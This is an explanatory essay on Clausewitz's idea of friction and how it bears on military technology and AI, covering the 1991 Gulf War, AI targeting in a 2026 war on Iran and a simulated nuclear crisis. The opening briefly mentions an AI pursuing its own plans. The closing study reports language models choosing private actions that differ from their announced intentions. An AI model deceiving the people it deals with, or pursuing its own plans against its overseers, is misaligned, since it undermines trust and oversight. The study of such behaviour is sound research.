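# Clausewitz's concept of friction and its use in AI strategy

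## What did Clausewitz mean by friction?

Friction is the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's word for the many small difficulties, such as late orders, tired men, bad roads and false reports, that make a real military operation fall short of its plan. In *On War*, he called it the only idea that corresponds, in a general way, to the difference between real war and war on paper. Armed forces still teach the concept, and writers on artificial intelligence also use it. Some argue that friction will slow states and organisations in getting results from AI. Others argue that an AI pursuing its own plans would meet the same friction as everyone else.

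Clausewitz (1780–1831) joined the Prussian army as a boy, fought in the wars against revolutionary France and Napoleon, and later headed the war academy in Berlin. He spent most of his last twelve years working on *On War* and died before finishing it. His widow, Marie von Brühl, published the manuscript in 1832. The American defence analyst Barry Watts notes in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004) that Clausewitz regarded only the first of *On War*'s 125 chapters as finished. The chapter on friction is therefore a draft, which is partly why people have had trouble with it.

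### From a letter to a theory

Clausewitz's earliest known use of the word "friction" is in a letter to Marie, his future wife, dated 29 September 1806. He was in the field with a grenadier battalion and worried about his teacher, Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who wanted Prussia to throw its full strength against Napoleon but could not get his way. The army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. Clausewitz asked how much a gifted man's effect must shrink when he is "paralyzed by constant friction with the opinions of others". Friction here meant resistance inside Prussia's own command, and had nothing to do with the enemy or the weather. The French beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt on 14 October. Watts stresses that Clausewitz wrote the letter before he knew how the campaign would end, so the idea did not begin as an excuse for losing it.

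Over the next six years he broadened the concept. In an 1811 lecture at the Berlin war college, he named two sources of "the friction of the whole machinery". One was the old complaint about internal difficulties that keep an army from carrying out a precise plan precisely, and the other was chance, which he said affects everything.

The following spring he sent an essay to the Prussian crown prince, whom he was tutoring, shortly before he resigned his commission to fight for Russia against Napoleon. Here he listed eight causes of friction:

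- too little knowledge of the enemy
- rumours
- doubt about one's own strength and position
- the habit troops have of exaggerating their own difficulties
- the gap between expectation and reality
- the fact that an army is never as strong as it looks on paper
- the difficulty of supply
- the temptation to drop a well-considered plan once the battlefield is in view

At least half of these are problems of bad information. Olivia Garard, a former US Marine officer, points out in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023) that the list comes at the end of the essay, after the principles of war. Clausewitz put it there because he thought the prince would find the principles easy to understand but hard to stay faithful to.

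Clausewitz was arguing against some military writers of the previous generation who hoped to turn war into a branch of natural science. Dietrich von Bülow, an officer who had never held a command, claimed in 1804 that success depended largely on the angle between lines drawn from the two ends of an army's base to its objective. If the angle was ninety degrees or more, he thought victory was about as certain as it could be. Scharnhorst had taught Clausewitz to distrust such theories. Scharnhorst thought a theory of war did more good by helping officers cope with surprises than by promising to eliminate them.

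### The argument of Book I, chapter 7

Clausewitz begins his chapter on friction by saying that war looks easy to people who have never seen it, and that even the simplest problem in higher mathematics seems more impressive to them. People who have seen war know that it is hard, but they struggle to explain what changed their view. His explanation is that "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult."

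Clausewitz illustrates friction with a traveller who, towards evening, expects to finish the last two stages of his journey easily. He has four or five leagues left on the high road, with post-horses (hired horses that travellers changed at each station). But at the next-to-last station he finds no fresh horses, or very bad ones. The road ahead is hilly and poor, the night is dark, and he ends up glad to reach even miserable lodging. Nobody opposed him, and no single obstacle was serious. Clausewitz says this happens all the time in war, through countless petty circumstances that no one can properly describe on paper. A commander with an iron will can push through them, but he wears down his own army in the process.

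Clausewitz attributes friction mostly to the fact that an army consists of people. In theory, discipline binds a battalion into a single piece, a zealous commander is responsible for carrying out its orders, and it moves with little friction. In reality, it remains a number of men, and the least important of them can cause delay or disorder. Danger and exhaustion make this much worse. The comparison with a machine holds only in part, because a machine has friction at a few points, while an army has it everywhere. Chance can therefore act on any part of the army and cause incidents that nobody could have predicted.

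Clausewitz uses the weather as an example of chance. Fog can keep an army from seeing the enemy in time, a battery from firing at the right moment, or a report from reaching the general. Rain can lengthen a battalion's march from three hours to perhaps eight, or keep cavalry from charging properly because the horses are stuck in heavy ground.

Clausewitz then compares action in war to walking in water, where even this most natural of movements is difficult. He likens a good theorist to a swimming teacher who demonstrates strokes on dry land, which look ridiculous to anyone who forgets about the water. Theorists who have never been in the water can teach only walking, which everyone already knows. Garard bases her reading on this image, arguing that friction is a condition in which people act rather than an object that gets in their way.

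Clausewitz gives two reasons why an officer can't learn about friction from a book. The first is that nobody who has not seen war can imagine its friction exactly, which he simply asserts and a sceptic can't test. The second and better reason is that friction calls for judgment in small decisions. A general makes great decisions rarely and can discuss them with others, but he makes small ones constantly, and they rarely repeat closely enough for a rule to help. He therefore needs a trained sense of what will and won't work, which Clausewitz calls tact and compares to the ease of a man used to society. Clausewitz does not think the best general is the one who dwells on friction most, and he complains that many experienced generals are over-anxious. A general should know friction so that he can overcome it where possible and avoid demanding a precision that it rules out.

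In the next chapter Clausewitz asks whether any oil can reduce this friction, and names just one, an army's habituation to war. He compares the veteran to someone whose eyes have adjusted to a dark room in which the novice sees nothing. Peacetime exercises are a weak substitute. They are still worth having if they include some real causes of friction, because a soldier who has met a difficulty even once is already half acquainted with it. A state long at peace should also hire foreign officers who have seen fighting. (Later armies added mission command, which means giving subordinates the aim and its purpose and leaving them to choose how to reach it.)

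### One word for two things

In the same chapter, Clausewitz lists danger, exertion, information and friction, then says that all four together make up "general friction", which confusingly makes friction a part of itself. In an earlier chapter he gives nearly the same list, but it ends with chance instead of friction.

Watts distinguishes two senses of friction. General friction is everything that separates real war from war on paper, whatever its source. Friction in the narrow sense is resistance inside one's own organisation, arising from its many people and machines. Clausewitz's 1806 letter and his battalion example both describe friction in the narrow sense. Chance events, such as storms, are a separate source of general friction because the army does not cause them. Watts then searches the rest of *On War* for anything else that fits the general definition and arrives at eight sources,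 though not the same eight that Clausewitz listed in 1812.

1. **Danger.** An officer under fire can no longer think through a choice that he would have found easy in camp.
2. **Physical exertion.** After eight hours' marching instead of three, a battalion arrives in no state to attack.
3. **Uncertain or faulty information.** The enemy stands behind a fog bank, and the general plans as if the field were empty.
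4. **Friction in the narrow sense.** Prussia goes to war in 1806 with three commanders-in-chief.
5. **Chance.** It rains on the morning of the cavalry charge.
6. **Physical and political limits on force.** American and Soviet leaders never used their nuclear weapons in the Cold War, because an all-out exchange would have served no useful end.
7. **The enemy's independent will.** A defeat that should have broken the losing side rallies it instead.
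8. **A mismatch of ends and means.** In Vietnam the US Army counted enemy dead, which did little to build a South Vietnamese state that could defend itself.

The first five are close to Clausewitz's own text. The last three are a reconstruction, Watts's guess at what Clausewitz would have concluded had he lived to revise the book. Watts admits that his list goes well beyond most readings of it. The sixth and eighth seem out of place beside wet roads and tired men, and they qualify only because the definition is so broad. If friction is everything that separates war from the plan, then blaming a failure on friction explains almost nothing unless the source is also identified.

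The seventh is open to dispute. Garard holds that friction comes from the condition of fighting and involves the adversary only indirectly. An enemy can create situations that increase it, but friction "itself is not something one can unleash." She is answering John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist, who complained in the margins of his copy of *On War* that Clausewitz thought only about reducing his own side's friction and never about increasing the enemy's. Watts finds at least hints in the book of the idea of increasing the enemy's friction. He also thinks that relative friction, the difference between the two sides' levels of friction, matters most, and he offers evidence from air combat.

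### Fog is one source among the eight

The fog of war, as the term is used here, is uncertainty about the enemy, the surroundings and one's own forces. It is the third item on Watts's list, and so one part of friction, though American officers usually speak of "fog and friction" as if the two were of equal rank. Other kinds of friction would remain even if a general had perfect information, such as the difficulty of moving the battalion through the rain.

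The phrase "fog of war" is later than Clausewitz. Pien van der Hoeven searched Clausewitz's complete works online for "Nebel des Krieges" and "Kriegsnebel" and found neither, as reported in *Fog of war* (2024), a column for the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*. Clausewitz did write that three quarters of the factors on which action in war rests lie more or less "im Nebel", in fog, but J. J. Graham's 1873 translation, the standard English version for a century, rendered this as "clouds". The word "fog" does appear in Graham's chapter on friction, where it means the weather, although Van der Hoeven says it does not occur in the translation.

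She credits the phrase to Colonel Lonsdale Hale, who lectured on "The Fog of War" at the English garrison town of Aldershot on 24 March 1896. Hale defined it as commanders' frequent ignorance of the strength and position of both friend and foe. *The Times* first printed the phrase when it announced his lecture. It later appeared occasionally in reports by the paper's military correspondent, who was Hale himself. Hale made the phrase known, but the poet McDonald Clarke had already written of a "waving fog of war" over Bunker Hill in 1836.

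### Twenty easy steps

A simple example, not from Clausewitz, shows how petty difficulties can ruin a plan. Suppose a plan has twenty independent steps, all of which must succeed, and each has a 97% chance of success. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so the plan fails nearly half the time even though no single step looks risky.

If each step allows one retry, again with a 97% chance of success and independent of the first attempt, a step fails only when both attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. The twenty-step plan then succeeds with probability 0.9991 to the twentieth power, about 98%, so one retry per step removes almost all of the friction.

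This depends heavily on failures being independent, which they are not in Clausewitz's example of fog. The same fog hid the enemy, kept the battery from firing and delayed the report, and a second messenger sent into it will probably get lost too. If a retry works only half the time once the first attempt has failed, each step succeeds 98.5% of the time and the plan about 74%. A shared cause can also make the plan more likely to succeed. If all twenty steps depended only on the weather, and the weather were bad on 3% of days, the plan would succeed 97% of the time without retries. On a bad day, however, every step would fail and retrying would be useless.

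Failures also cause further failures. Garard retells the traveller's story with an airline passenger whose plane arrives late. The airline moves the plane to another gate, maintenance takes more time, and the delays eventually push the crew past its permitted working hours, so the airline cancels the flight. Retrying a failed step also takes time, which adds to such delays. In war, an enemy who has watched the first attempt can also prepare for the second.

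### Chaos or planning?

Clausewitz's readers disagree about what use he thought a plan was if such incidents can't be calculated. In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992), the historian Alan Beyerchen reads the whole of *On War* as an account of a nonlinear process. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes and the whole equals the sum of its parts. A nonlinear system lacks at least one of these properties, and some are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails.

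Beyerchen's strongest evidence is an image from Clausewitz's first chapter, where a theory of war must stay balanced between passion, chance and policy, like an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum released over three equal magnets follows a long, irregular path, and a second release will almost certainly not repeat it, because nobody can let go from exactly the same point twice. Friction, on this reading, is how causes too small to notice grow into large effects. A lost horseshoe nail can lose a battle, but no one can work out beforehand which nail it will be. Beyerchen claims that Clausewitz saw war as this kind of mixture of order and unpredictability, not that he anticipated chaos theory.

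Terence Holmes replied in 2007 that such commentators had overlooked planning, a dominant theme of *On War*. Clausewitz knew that the enemy would react, and according to Holmes he concluded that a plan must try to predict the reactions and build them in. Holmes observes that where Clausewitz writes of guessing, the German verb is *erraten*, which means to guess correctly. Friction makes any plan enormously hard to carry out, and for Holmes this is why Clausewitz needs his idea of the military genius, who is above all the person who can get the plan executed despite friction.

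Clausewitz's writings on friction support Holmes more than Beyerchen's essay suggests. In 1812 Clausewitz counted abandoning good plans as a *form* of friction, which would be odd if he thought planning was hopeless. Most of chapter 7 describes many small losses adding up, rather than one small cause growing into a disaster. The traveller in Clausewitz's example reaches his destination, though late and uncomfortable, and a planner can allow for such delays by setting aside eight hours for a three-hour march.

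The insignificant soldier and the incidents that defy calculation support Beyerchen's reading, though. He also concedes that one can foresee the general pattern of a nonlinear system, though not its actual path, so the two men disagree less than they seem to. They still differ on how much a margin can protect against. Eight hours will cover the delay from most wet roads, but no one can say what margin would cover the nail. A commander who fears that sort of failure has to count on noticing it early and changing the plan.

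## How do armed forces plan for friction, and has better technology reduced it?

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, wrote in his 1871 essay "On Strategy" that "no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first contact" with the enemy's main force, in the translation given by WIST, an online collection of quotations. People usually quote him as making the stronger claim that no plan survives contact with the enemy. Moltke expected to make new decisions after the first big battle, whatever he had planned, because a victory or a defeat changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what follows. An army can still plan its approach to the battlefield in detail, because the enemy has had little chance to interfere by then. After the battle, it needs people who can cope when the plan no longer applies.

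### Planning for things to go wrong

*Warfighting* (1997), a short manual that the U.S. Marine Corps still lists as current, treats friction as a basic feature of war. It tells Marines to reduce the friction they cause themselves, but says it is more important to fight well despite friction.

The Corps blames self-induced friction on things like vague goals, poor coordination, and complicated plans and technology. This is friction in the narrow sense, and the obvious remedy is a simpler plan, because it has fewer steps that can fail. Cutting the twenty-step plan in the earlier example to ten steps raises its chance of success from about 54% to about 74%.

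Chance events such as rain can still disrupt a simple plan, so planners allow extra time and keep some troops in reserve. The extra time makes up for a slow march, and the reserve can replace a unit that gets lost. But extra time also helps the enemy prepare, and troops in reserve are missing from the attack. The Marine Corps wants commanders to concentrate their strength and accept some risk elsewhere, which limits how much they can hold back. It also tells them to plan for likely contingencies and to shape events so that they still have several options at the decisive moment.

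Training addresses danger and exhaustion, which affect people rather than plans. In a drill, troops repeat a task until they can do it the same way every time. Garard connects such habits with what Clausewitz called methodism, the use of fixed routines that let many individuals keep acting together under pressure. Exercises are for practising judgement, so the Corps wants them to include uncertainty, stress, disorder and, above all, an opponent who can act freely. An exercise with a scripted opponent leaves out one of the main sources of friction, the enemy's independent will. The Corps admits that even a good exercise cannot fully reproduce combat.

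Under mission command, which the Marine Corps calls mission tactics, a subordinate knows the purpose of his orders and can choose the method himself. This helps him deal with uncertainty and avoids the delay of asking headquarters what to do. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy can't reinforce a town, and its captain sees the enemy wading across a ford downstream. Because he knows the purpose, he can act on information that headquarters doesn't have yet and move to the ford at once. He would stay at the bridge if he knew only the task.

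Decentralised command is demanding because it needs good judgement at every level, whereas a centralised army needs, in theory, only one competent commander. Senior officers also have to tolerate mistakes. The US Marine Corps wants them to be lenient about errors of boldness and severe about inaction, and it does not accept a lack of orders as an excuse for doing nothing. The method also depends on subordinates understanding their commander's intent, and misunderstanding it is another source of friction.

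The Corps also tries to increase the enemy's friction, mainly through speed. If one side keeps acting before the other has dealt with its last move, the slower side's reactions come later and later until they no longer matter.

### The promise of the 1990s

Some American officers and analysts came to think that technology would make much of this unnecessary. Admiral William Owens, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, argued in 1995 that technology could lift the fog of war and let commanders "see and understand everything on a battlefield". As Watts describes the idea, the military would connect sensors and weapons, most of which already existed, so that it could detect, track and classify most or all of the important objects in a cube of space 200 nautical miles on a side. A study group at a Washington policy centre had gone further in 1993, predicting that one side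 would get near-perfect information within minutes or seconds while the other got none.

If this were right, the case for mission command would be weaker, because a headquarters that sees everything has less reason to delegate. The U.S. Marine Corps warned that advanced information technology would encourage superiors to control subordinates too closely, and that any technical advantage would last only until someone found a countermeasure.

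Watts tested the claim in a study published in 1996 and revised in 2004. He had flown F-4 fighters over North Vietnam in 1967–68, and he knew the records of the 1991 Gulf War well because he had led part of the US Air Force's official survey of its air campaign.

### What went wrong in a very successful war

The American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait had satellites, laser-guided bombs and stealth aircraft. This technology worked, and any account of friction has to allow for that. The coalition won easily. Iraq lost 33 aircraft in air-to-air combat, and the coalition is believed to have lost one. Two prototype radar planes could follow vehicles across large areas of ground, even at night. When at least two Iraqi brigades tried to move south on 30 January, coalition aircraft stopped them before they reached the Saudi border.

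Even so, Watts found friction on the winning side at every level. Because of low cloud over Baghdad, F-117 stealth aircraft aborted or failed in over half of their scheduled strikes on nights two and three. The general planning the air campaign came to regard the weather as his biggest problem, ahead of the Iraqi air force. Iraqi guns and short-range missiles also forced aircraft to bomb from higher up. Laser-guided bombs stayed accurate, but most F-16s carried unguided bombs, which could now miss by 120 feet even if the pilot and the bombing computer did everything right.

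Bad information did more lasting damage. The coalition wanted to destroy Iraq's nuclear programme, but by the last days of the war it had identified fewer than half of the sites, and laser-guided bombs were of little use against sites it didn't know about. US intelligence then had eight nuclear targets on its list, while inspectors eventually found 39 facilities at 19 locations. Much of the gap was Iraq's doing. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq had switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, which did not require large reactors that were easy to hit. It pursued three enrichment methods at once, dispersed the work and built decoys.

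The Republican Guard, Iraq's best-equipped troops, escaped for several reasons. US Marines were to attack towards Kuwait City from the south while two army corps swung round from the west to destroy the Guard. The Marines expected to need three days and the army seven to ten, so the Marines were likely to push the Iraqis out before the army could cut them off. On the first morning, the theatre commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, heard of demolitions in Kuwait City that suggested a withdrawal, and he brought the main attack forward by most of a day. That evening, Lieutenant General Frederick Franks, who commanded one of the two corps, consulted his division commanders and halted until daybreak, which Schwarzkopf had not intended. Franks was using his own judgement, as mission command requires, but he and Schwarzkopf understood the operation differently.

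The army also kept its units in line with each other to avoid exposing their flanks. Watts regards this as an attempt to minimise friction in the narrow sense, and thinks it made the coalition miss its chance to encircle the Republican Guard. Army veterans of the campaign angrily disputed a similar criticism in the 1990s. By the fourth day, many commanders had barely slept, and Schwarzkopf did not know where his own leading troops were. On 1 March, about 840 Iraqi tanks remained outside coalition control, at least 365 of which belonged to the Guard. In October 1994, Guard divisions again massed on Kuwait's border, and the United States had to rush some 14,000 personnel back to the Gulf.

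The radar planes had shown heavy traffic heading north from Kuwait City around midnight on the second night of the ground war. The coalition could see that a retreat was under way, but much of the Iraqi armour still escaped. Owens's argument was mostly about fog, which the radar had partly lifted here, but other kinds of friction remained.

### Did friction shrink?

These failures refute the claim that technology had abolished friction by 1991. Refuting the weaker claim that technology had reduced friction would require a way to measure it. Watts concedes that no overall measure exists, and he doubts that anyone could build one. It would have to put danger, bad weather, faulty intelligence and muddled aims on a single scale.

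Instead, he roughly compares the Gulf War with Germany's defeat of France and the Low Countries in May 1940. Both campaigns were short and lopsided, and in both the winner let a large force escape (338,000 Allied troops got away from Dunkirk). He looks at how quickly each side could decide and act, and how many good options it had left. In both cases, he says, it was like chess with the winner getting two moves for each of the loser's. He infers that the gap in friction between the two sides had not changed much in half a century.

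This is weak evidence. Watts chose two campaigns because they were alike, and he scored them by informed impression. More importantly, he compared the gap between the sides. If technology had halved everyone's friction between 1940 and 1991, the faster side could still have made two moves for each one its opponent made. His comparison is therefore little help in judging whether friction as a whole had fallen.

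A defender of Owens could also object that the 1991 war came too early to test his proposal, which was to connect sensors and weapons into one network. The coalition had only two prototype radar planes, and one of its generals could not locate his own troops. Watts replied in 2004 that he had seen no sign of progress in NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, though he gives no figures for it. He also pointed to the American difficulties in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, but those came mostly from a mismatch of ends and means, and better tracking of tanks was unlikely to produce a stable Iraqi government.

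### Counting in the air

Watts's best evidence comes from air combat, which involves few participants, relies heavily on technology and produces countable results. Its outcomes depend on situation awareness, a combatant's correct and timely grasp of who is where and doing what.

American analysts reconstructed the air battles over Vietnam between December 1971 and January 1973 in which either side lost an aircraft to the other. The two sides lost 112 aircraft, 75 North Vietnamese and 37 American. In 67 cases, the crew apparently never knew it was under attack, and in another 24 it found out too late to do anything useful. Together, these cases made up 81% of the losses. Pilots from the Second World War had guessed at similar figures, 80% for the German ace Erich Hartmann and 90% for the American Mark Hubbard, even though air forces had since switched to jet fighters and added guided missiles.

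The 80% figure is a share of losses. It leaves out crews who failed to notice an enemy and got home anyway, so it can't show how much more dangerous it is to be unaware. The share could also stay at 80% while the number of losses fell steeply. Watts treats the stable share as a sign that friction had not noticeably diminished, which is more than the data can show. The data do show that surprise still accounted for most losses after aircraft had improved.

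Trials can do better, because the organisers control who has which equipment. Watts draws on four.

| Trial | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIMVAL, late 1970s | Real aircraft over an instrumented range in Nevada. F-15s and F-14s fought F-5Es, which stood in for Soviet MiG-21s. 540 planned engagements, up to two against four, to compare five designs of heat-seeking missile. | Small hardware advantages tended to wash out as opponents adapted. |
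| ACEVAL, late 1970s | Same range and aircraft types. 360 planned engagements, up to four against four, varying the numbers on each side and the help from ground controllers. | Human interactions mattered about five times as much as the factors under test. |
| AMRAAM evaluation, from 1981 | Flight simulators, with crews from ordinary units. More than 1,200 planned engagements. One side had a new medium-range radar-guided missile. | Situation awareness was the most important single factor. |
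| JTIDS trial, 1993–94 | Twenty F-15s with a new data link, in fights from four against four to eight against eighteen. | The side with the link won by four to one or better. |

The first two trials were flawed because pilots had to identify a target by eye before firing, which took away much of the benefit of long-range missiles. Some experienced fighter pilots thought the results showed that hardware would decide future fights, and by 1979 opinion was badly split. The AMRAAM evaluation was partly a response to those pilots. It let crews fire from beyond visual range in half of the standard scenarios, and situational awareness still mattered most. Watts adds that the side with better hardware did better overall, but any single fight usually depended on small differences, most often in which side better understood what was happening.

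Large fights were particularly confusing. Pilots have to divide the enemy aircraft among themselves, and if two pilots chase the same target, another enemy goes unpursued. An analyst later reviewed about 140 of the four-against-four fights flown around ACEVAL and found none in which the pilots had divided the targets perfectly. In the most notorious fight, all eight aircraft were lost to simulated shots within two minutes.

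JTIDS addressed this problem by showing each pilot which aircraft were friendly, which were hostile, and which targets the other pilots in the flight had already chosen. The opponents had roughly the same combination of F-15s and airborne radar planes that had shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without loss in 1991. The pilots with JTIDS still achieved an exchange ratio (enemy aircraft destroyed for each of their own lost) of at least four to one.

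### An advantage over the enemy

Watts concludes that technology can shift relative friction, the gap between the two sides, but can't abolish friction itself. He thinks this gap is what matters in combat, so he regards the hope of eliminating one's own friction as a distraction. If both sides had JTIDS, every pilot would see more than before, and the advantage would again go to whoever used the information faster. The Pentagon's *Joint Vision 2020* took a similar position, setting out to seek a "frictional imbalance" while accepting that the basic sources of friction would remain. Owens, however, continued to argue that new technology challenged the old dictums about fog and friction.

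The first half of Watts's conclusion is well supported, because a data link gave one side a large advantage in a fair test against good opponents. But the same result shows that technology can reduce friction in absolute terms, at least for a particular task, since the pilots with the link knew more about what was going on. Watts accepts this but replies that friction will then grow elsewhere, often where nobody can predict. He gives plausible examples, such as an enemy who feeds false data into the network, or commanders who feel they must decide faster because they can see more. Still, without an overall measure of friction, no one can check whether the new friction is as large as the old, and a claim that friction always turns up somewhere is very hard to disprove.

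Watts's trials also all had people in the cockpit or at the controls of a simulator, so they are good evidence only about human crews. He traces much of friction to limits of human attention and endurance that he thinks no technology will remove while people do the fighting. That part of his argument no longer applies if machines replace the people, although the machines would have limits of their own.

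He makes two other arguments that do not depend on human weakness: important information is scattered across a battlefield, so no one place has all of it in time, and combat can be chaotic, like the pendulum over Beyerchen's magnets. For the second, he cites a very simple computer model of a land battle that James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa built at the RAND Corporation in 1991. Two forces wear each other down by fixed equations, and each calls up reinforcements when the balance of strength passes a set threshold. When one side started with 500 troops, the other could win with as few as 884 and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changed back and forth in between. The model did not include fear, fatigue or bad weather. The reversals came from each side reacting to the state of the battle, since they generally disappeared when the researchers fixed the timing of the reinforcements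 in advance. The researchers warned against assuming that real battles behave the same way.

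## Does AI let armed forces and states act faster, or does it move the friction elsewhere?

Automation should remove some of the friction that Watts traced to human limits. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, argues that new sensors, networks and autonomous systems appear to reduce some kinds of friction and worsen others, and may add new ones. That is probably right, but too general to help anyone decide what to automate. Watts's list of eight sources of friction allows a more specific answer.

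### What AI does to each of the eight sources

Of the sources of friction, AI is best at reducing danger and physical exertion. Software feels no fear and doesn't tire, whereas many commanders in the 1991 ground war worked less well after four days without a break. But the people who remain may get little relief. Hughes, an American attack pilot, pointed out in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (2020) that each time fighter aircraft became easier to fly, air forces gave their crews more sensors and weapons to manage, and expected the same to happen with AI.

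AI can't prevent chance events such as rain, but it can rework a plan in minutes when they happen. In the earlier twenty-step plan, this would make it easier to retry a failed step. But if the same model supports all twenty steps, a mistake it tends to make can spoil several of them at once, as the fog did, and asking it again won't help much.

AI has a mixed effect on uncertainty, because it can sift far more data than people can, but its conclusions depend on what the data contain. Lindsay (2023) observes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI has had plentiful data, many chances to practise and stable rules, while wars are rare and anarchic. The lack of practice now matters somewhat less, because language models learn from text on nearly every subject and don't need thousands of earlier wars. But the shortage of data is still a problem, because a model can't learn from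 general training who is using a particular building this month.

The enemy's independent will may become a bigger problem, since opponents can try to fool machines. During the Vietnam War, American forces used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this expensive project mildly successful at best and easy to spoof. In a newer example from Hughes, a few strips of tape made a driverless car read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit.

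Friction in the narrow sense changes form. AI replaces some of the people whose work had to be coordinated, but Lindsay argues that a cheap substitute makes whatever is used with it more valuable. Armed forces that adopt AI need clean data, compatible systems and people who can judge the output, and he warns that the resulting administration could become unmanageable. They also come to depend on suppliers. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's language model, after a contract dispute. Hours later, US Central Command was using it in strikes on Iran, and Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, notes that removing it would take months.

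AI does little to reduce the last two sources of friction, the limits on force and the mismatch of ends and means, because they depend on what governments want and will risk. It may even hide a mismatch of ends and means. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) describes using language models while working as a planner at U.S. Forces Japan, a headquarters with military, diplomatic and alliance duties. The models quickly produced tidy plans that fitted these duties under one purpose, but each plan broke down in a different place. These failures were useful because they persuaded the planners to recommend keeping three separate roles. But Denzel warns that a tidy plan lets a staff avoid deciding which aim matters most. Planners had to dwell on such questions when drafting was slow.

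### Faster targeting in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The main American targeting tool was Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. It puts data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one map, marks possible targets and suggests what could strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before.

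Much of this speed comes from reducing friction in the narrow sense. Operators used to move each detection by hand through eight or nine systems, and now they use one. Drew Cukor, who founded the Maven programme, said that people once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq War, which had drawn on more than 2,000 staff.

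The campaign slowed after the first day. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that after three weeks it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites White House figures that average about 340 a day over the first 38 days. Armed forces usually prepare many targets before a war begins, so it is hard to tell how much Maven contributed to the opening speed.

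On that first day, an American missile strike also hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian state media said the strike killed 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, an American television station. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to the military's preliminary findings, the school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, and officers had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

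Much of this failure was friction inside the organisation, although it looks like fog. Years earlier, an intelligence analyst on the American side had recorded changes at the site. The Decoder, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, names the two central failures as that missed note and systems that did not communicate with each other. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that three sources told CNN the military had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

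Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. According to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that people had made mistakes all along the targeting chain and that AI was not the cause. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's partisan newsletter post, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), relayed Bloomberg's report under a headline that mentions only AI as a cause. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. AI could have made the faulty intelligence harder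 for people to catch even if it did not create it.

Suppose one target record in 500 is wrong. A force that makes 100 strikes a day will act on a bad record about once every five days, and one that makes 1,000 will do so about twice a day. If the number of people checking the records stays the same, they will also have a tenth as much time for each one. But in this case, ProPublica reported that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team for limiting civilian harm from ten people to one, although it refilled a few posts for the war.

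Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could well help, because comparing thousands of old records with recent images is tedious work that suits a machine. But if similar models both find and check the targets, they may share blind spots.

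CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. Public evidence can't confirm or refute this, because nobody has published an error rate for the campaign, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and CSIS reports dramatic improvement since then. The Minab inquiry might provide more evidence, but advisers to the defence secretary told staff in October that it would not be made public until after the November elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

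### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

If both sides in a crisis rely on AI, each system has to interpret what the other does. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention. Each then privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which did not have to match the announcement.

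Payne added accidents to imitate the fog of war. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. It disclosed the accident only to that player, so the opponent saw the action but had no direct way to tell it from a deliberate attack. An accident therefore created a mismatch between a player's signals and actions. When one model faced a rival with such a mismatch, its reasoning weighed deception against poor impulse control and concluded that "we should assume the former". The simulation also kept an opponent's worst breaches of its word fresh in each model's memory while other events faded, so a single serious accident could do lasting damage.

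The game's rules generated the accidents, so their frequency doesn't indicate how much friction a real crisis would contain. An average game had about 16 turns, or roughly 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had, for illustration, a 5% chance of going wrong, about 80% of games would include at least one accident. The simulation is better evidence of how models reason under uncertainty and pressure. Claude won all of its games against the other models when there was no deadline but only a third when there was one, while GPT-5.2's share rose from none to three quarters. The samples are small and newer models have since replaced these, but the results suggest that time pressure can greatly change how a model plays, even though models don't tire.

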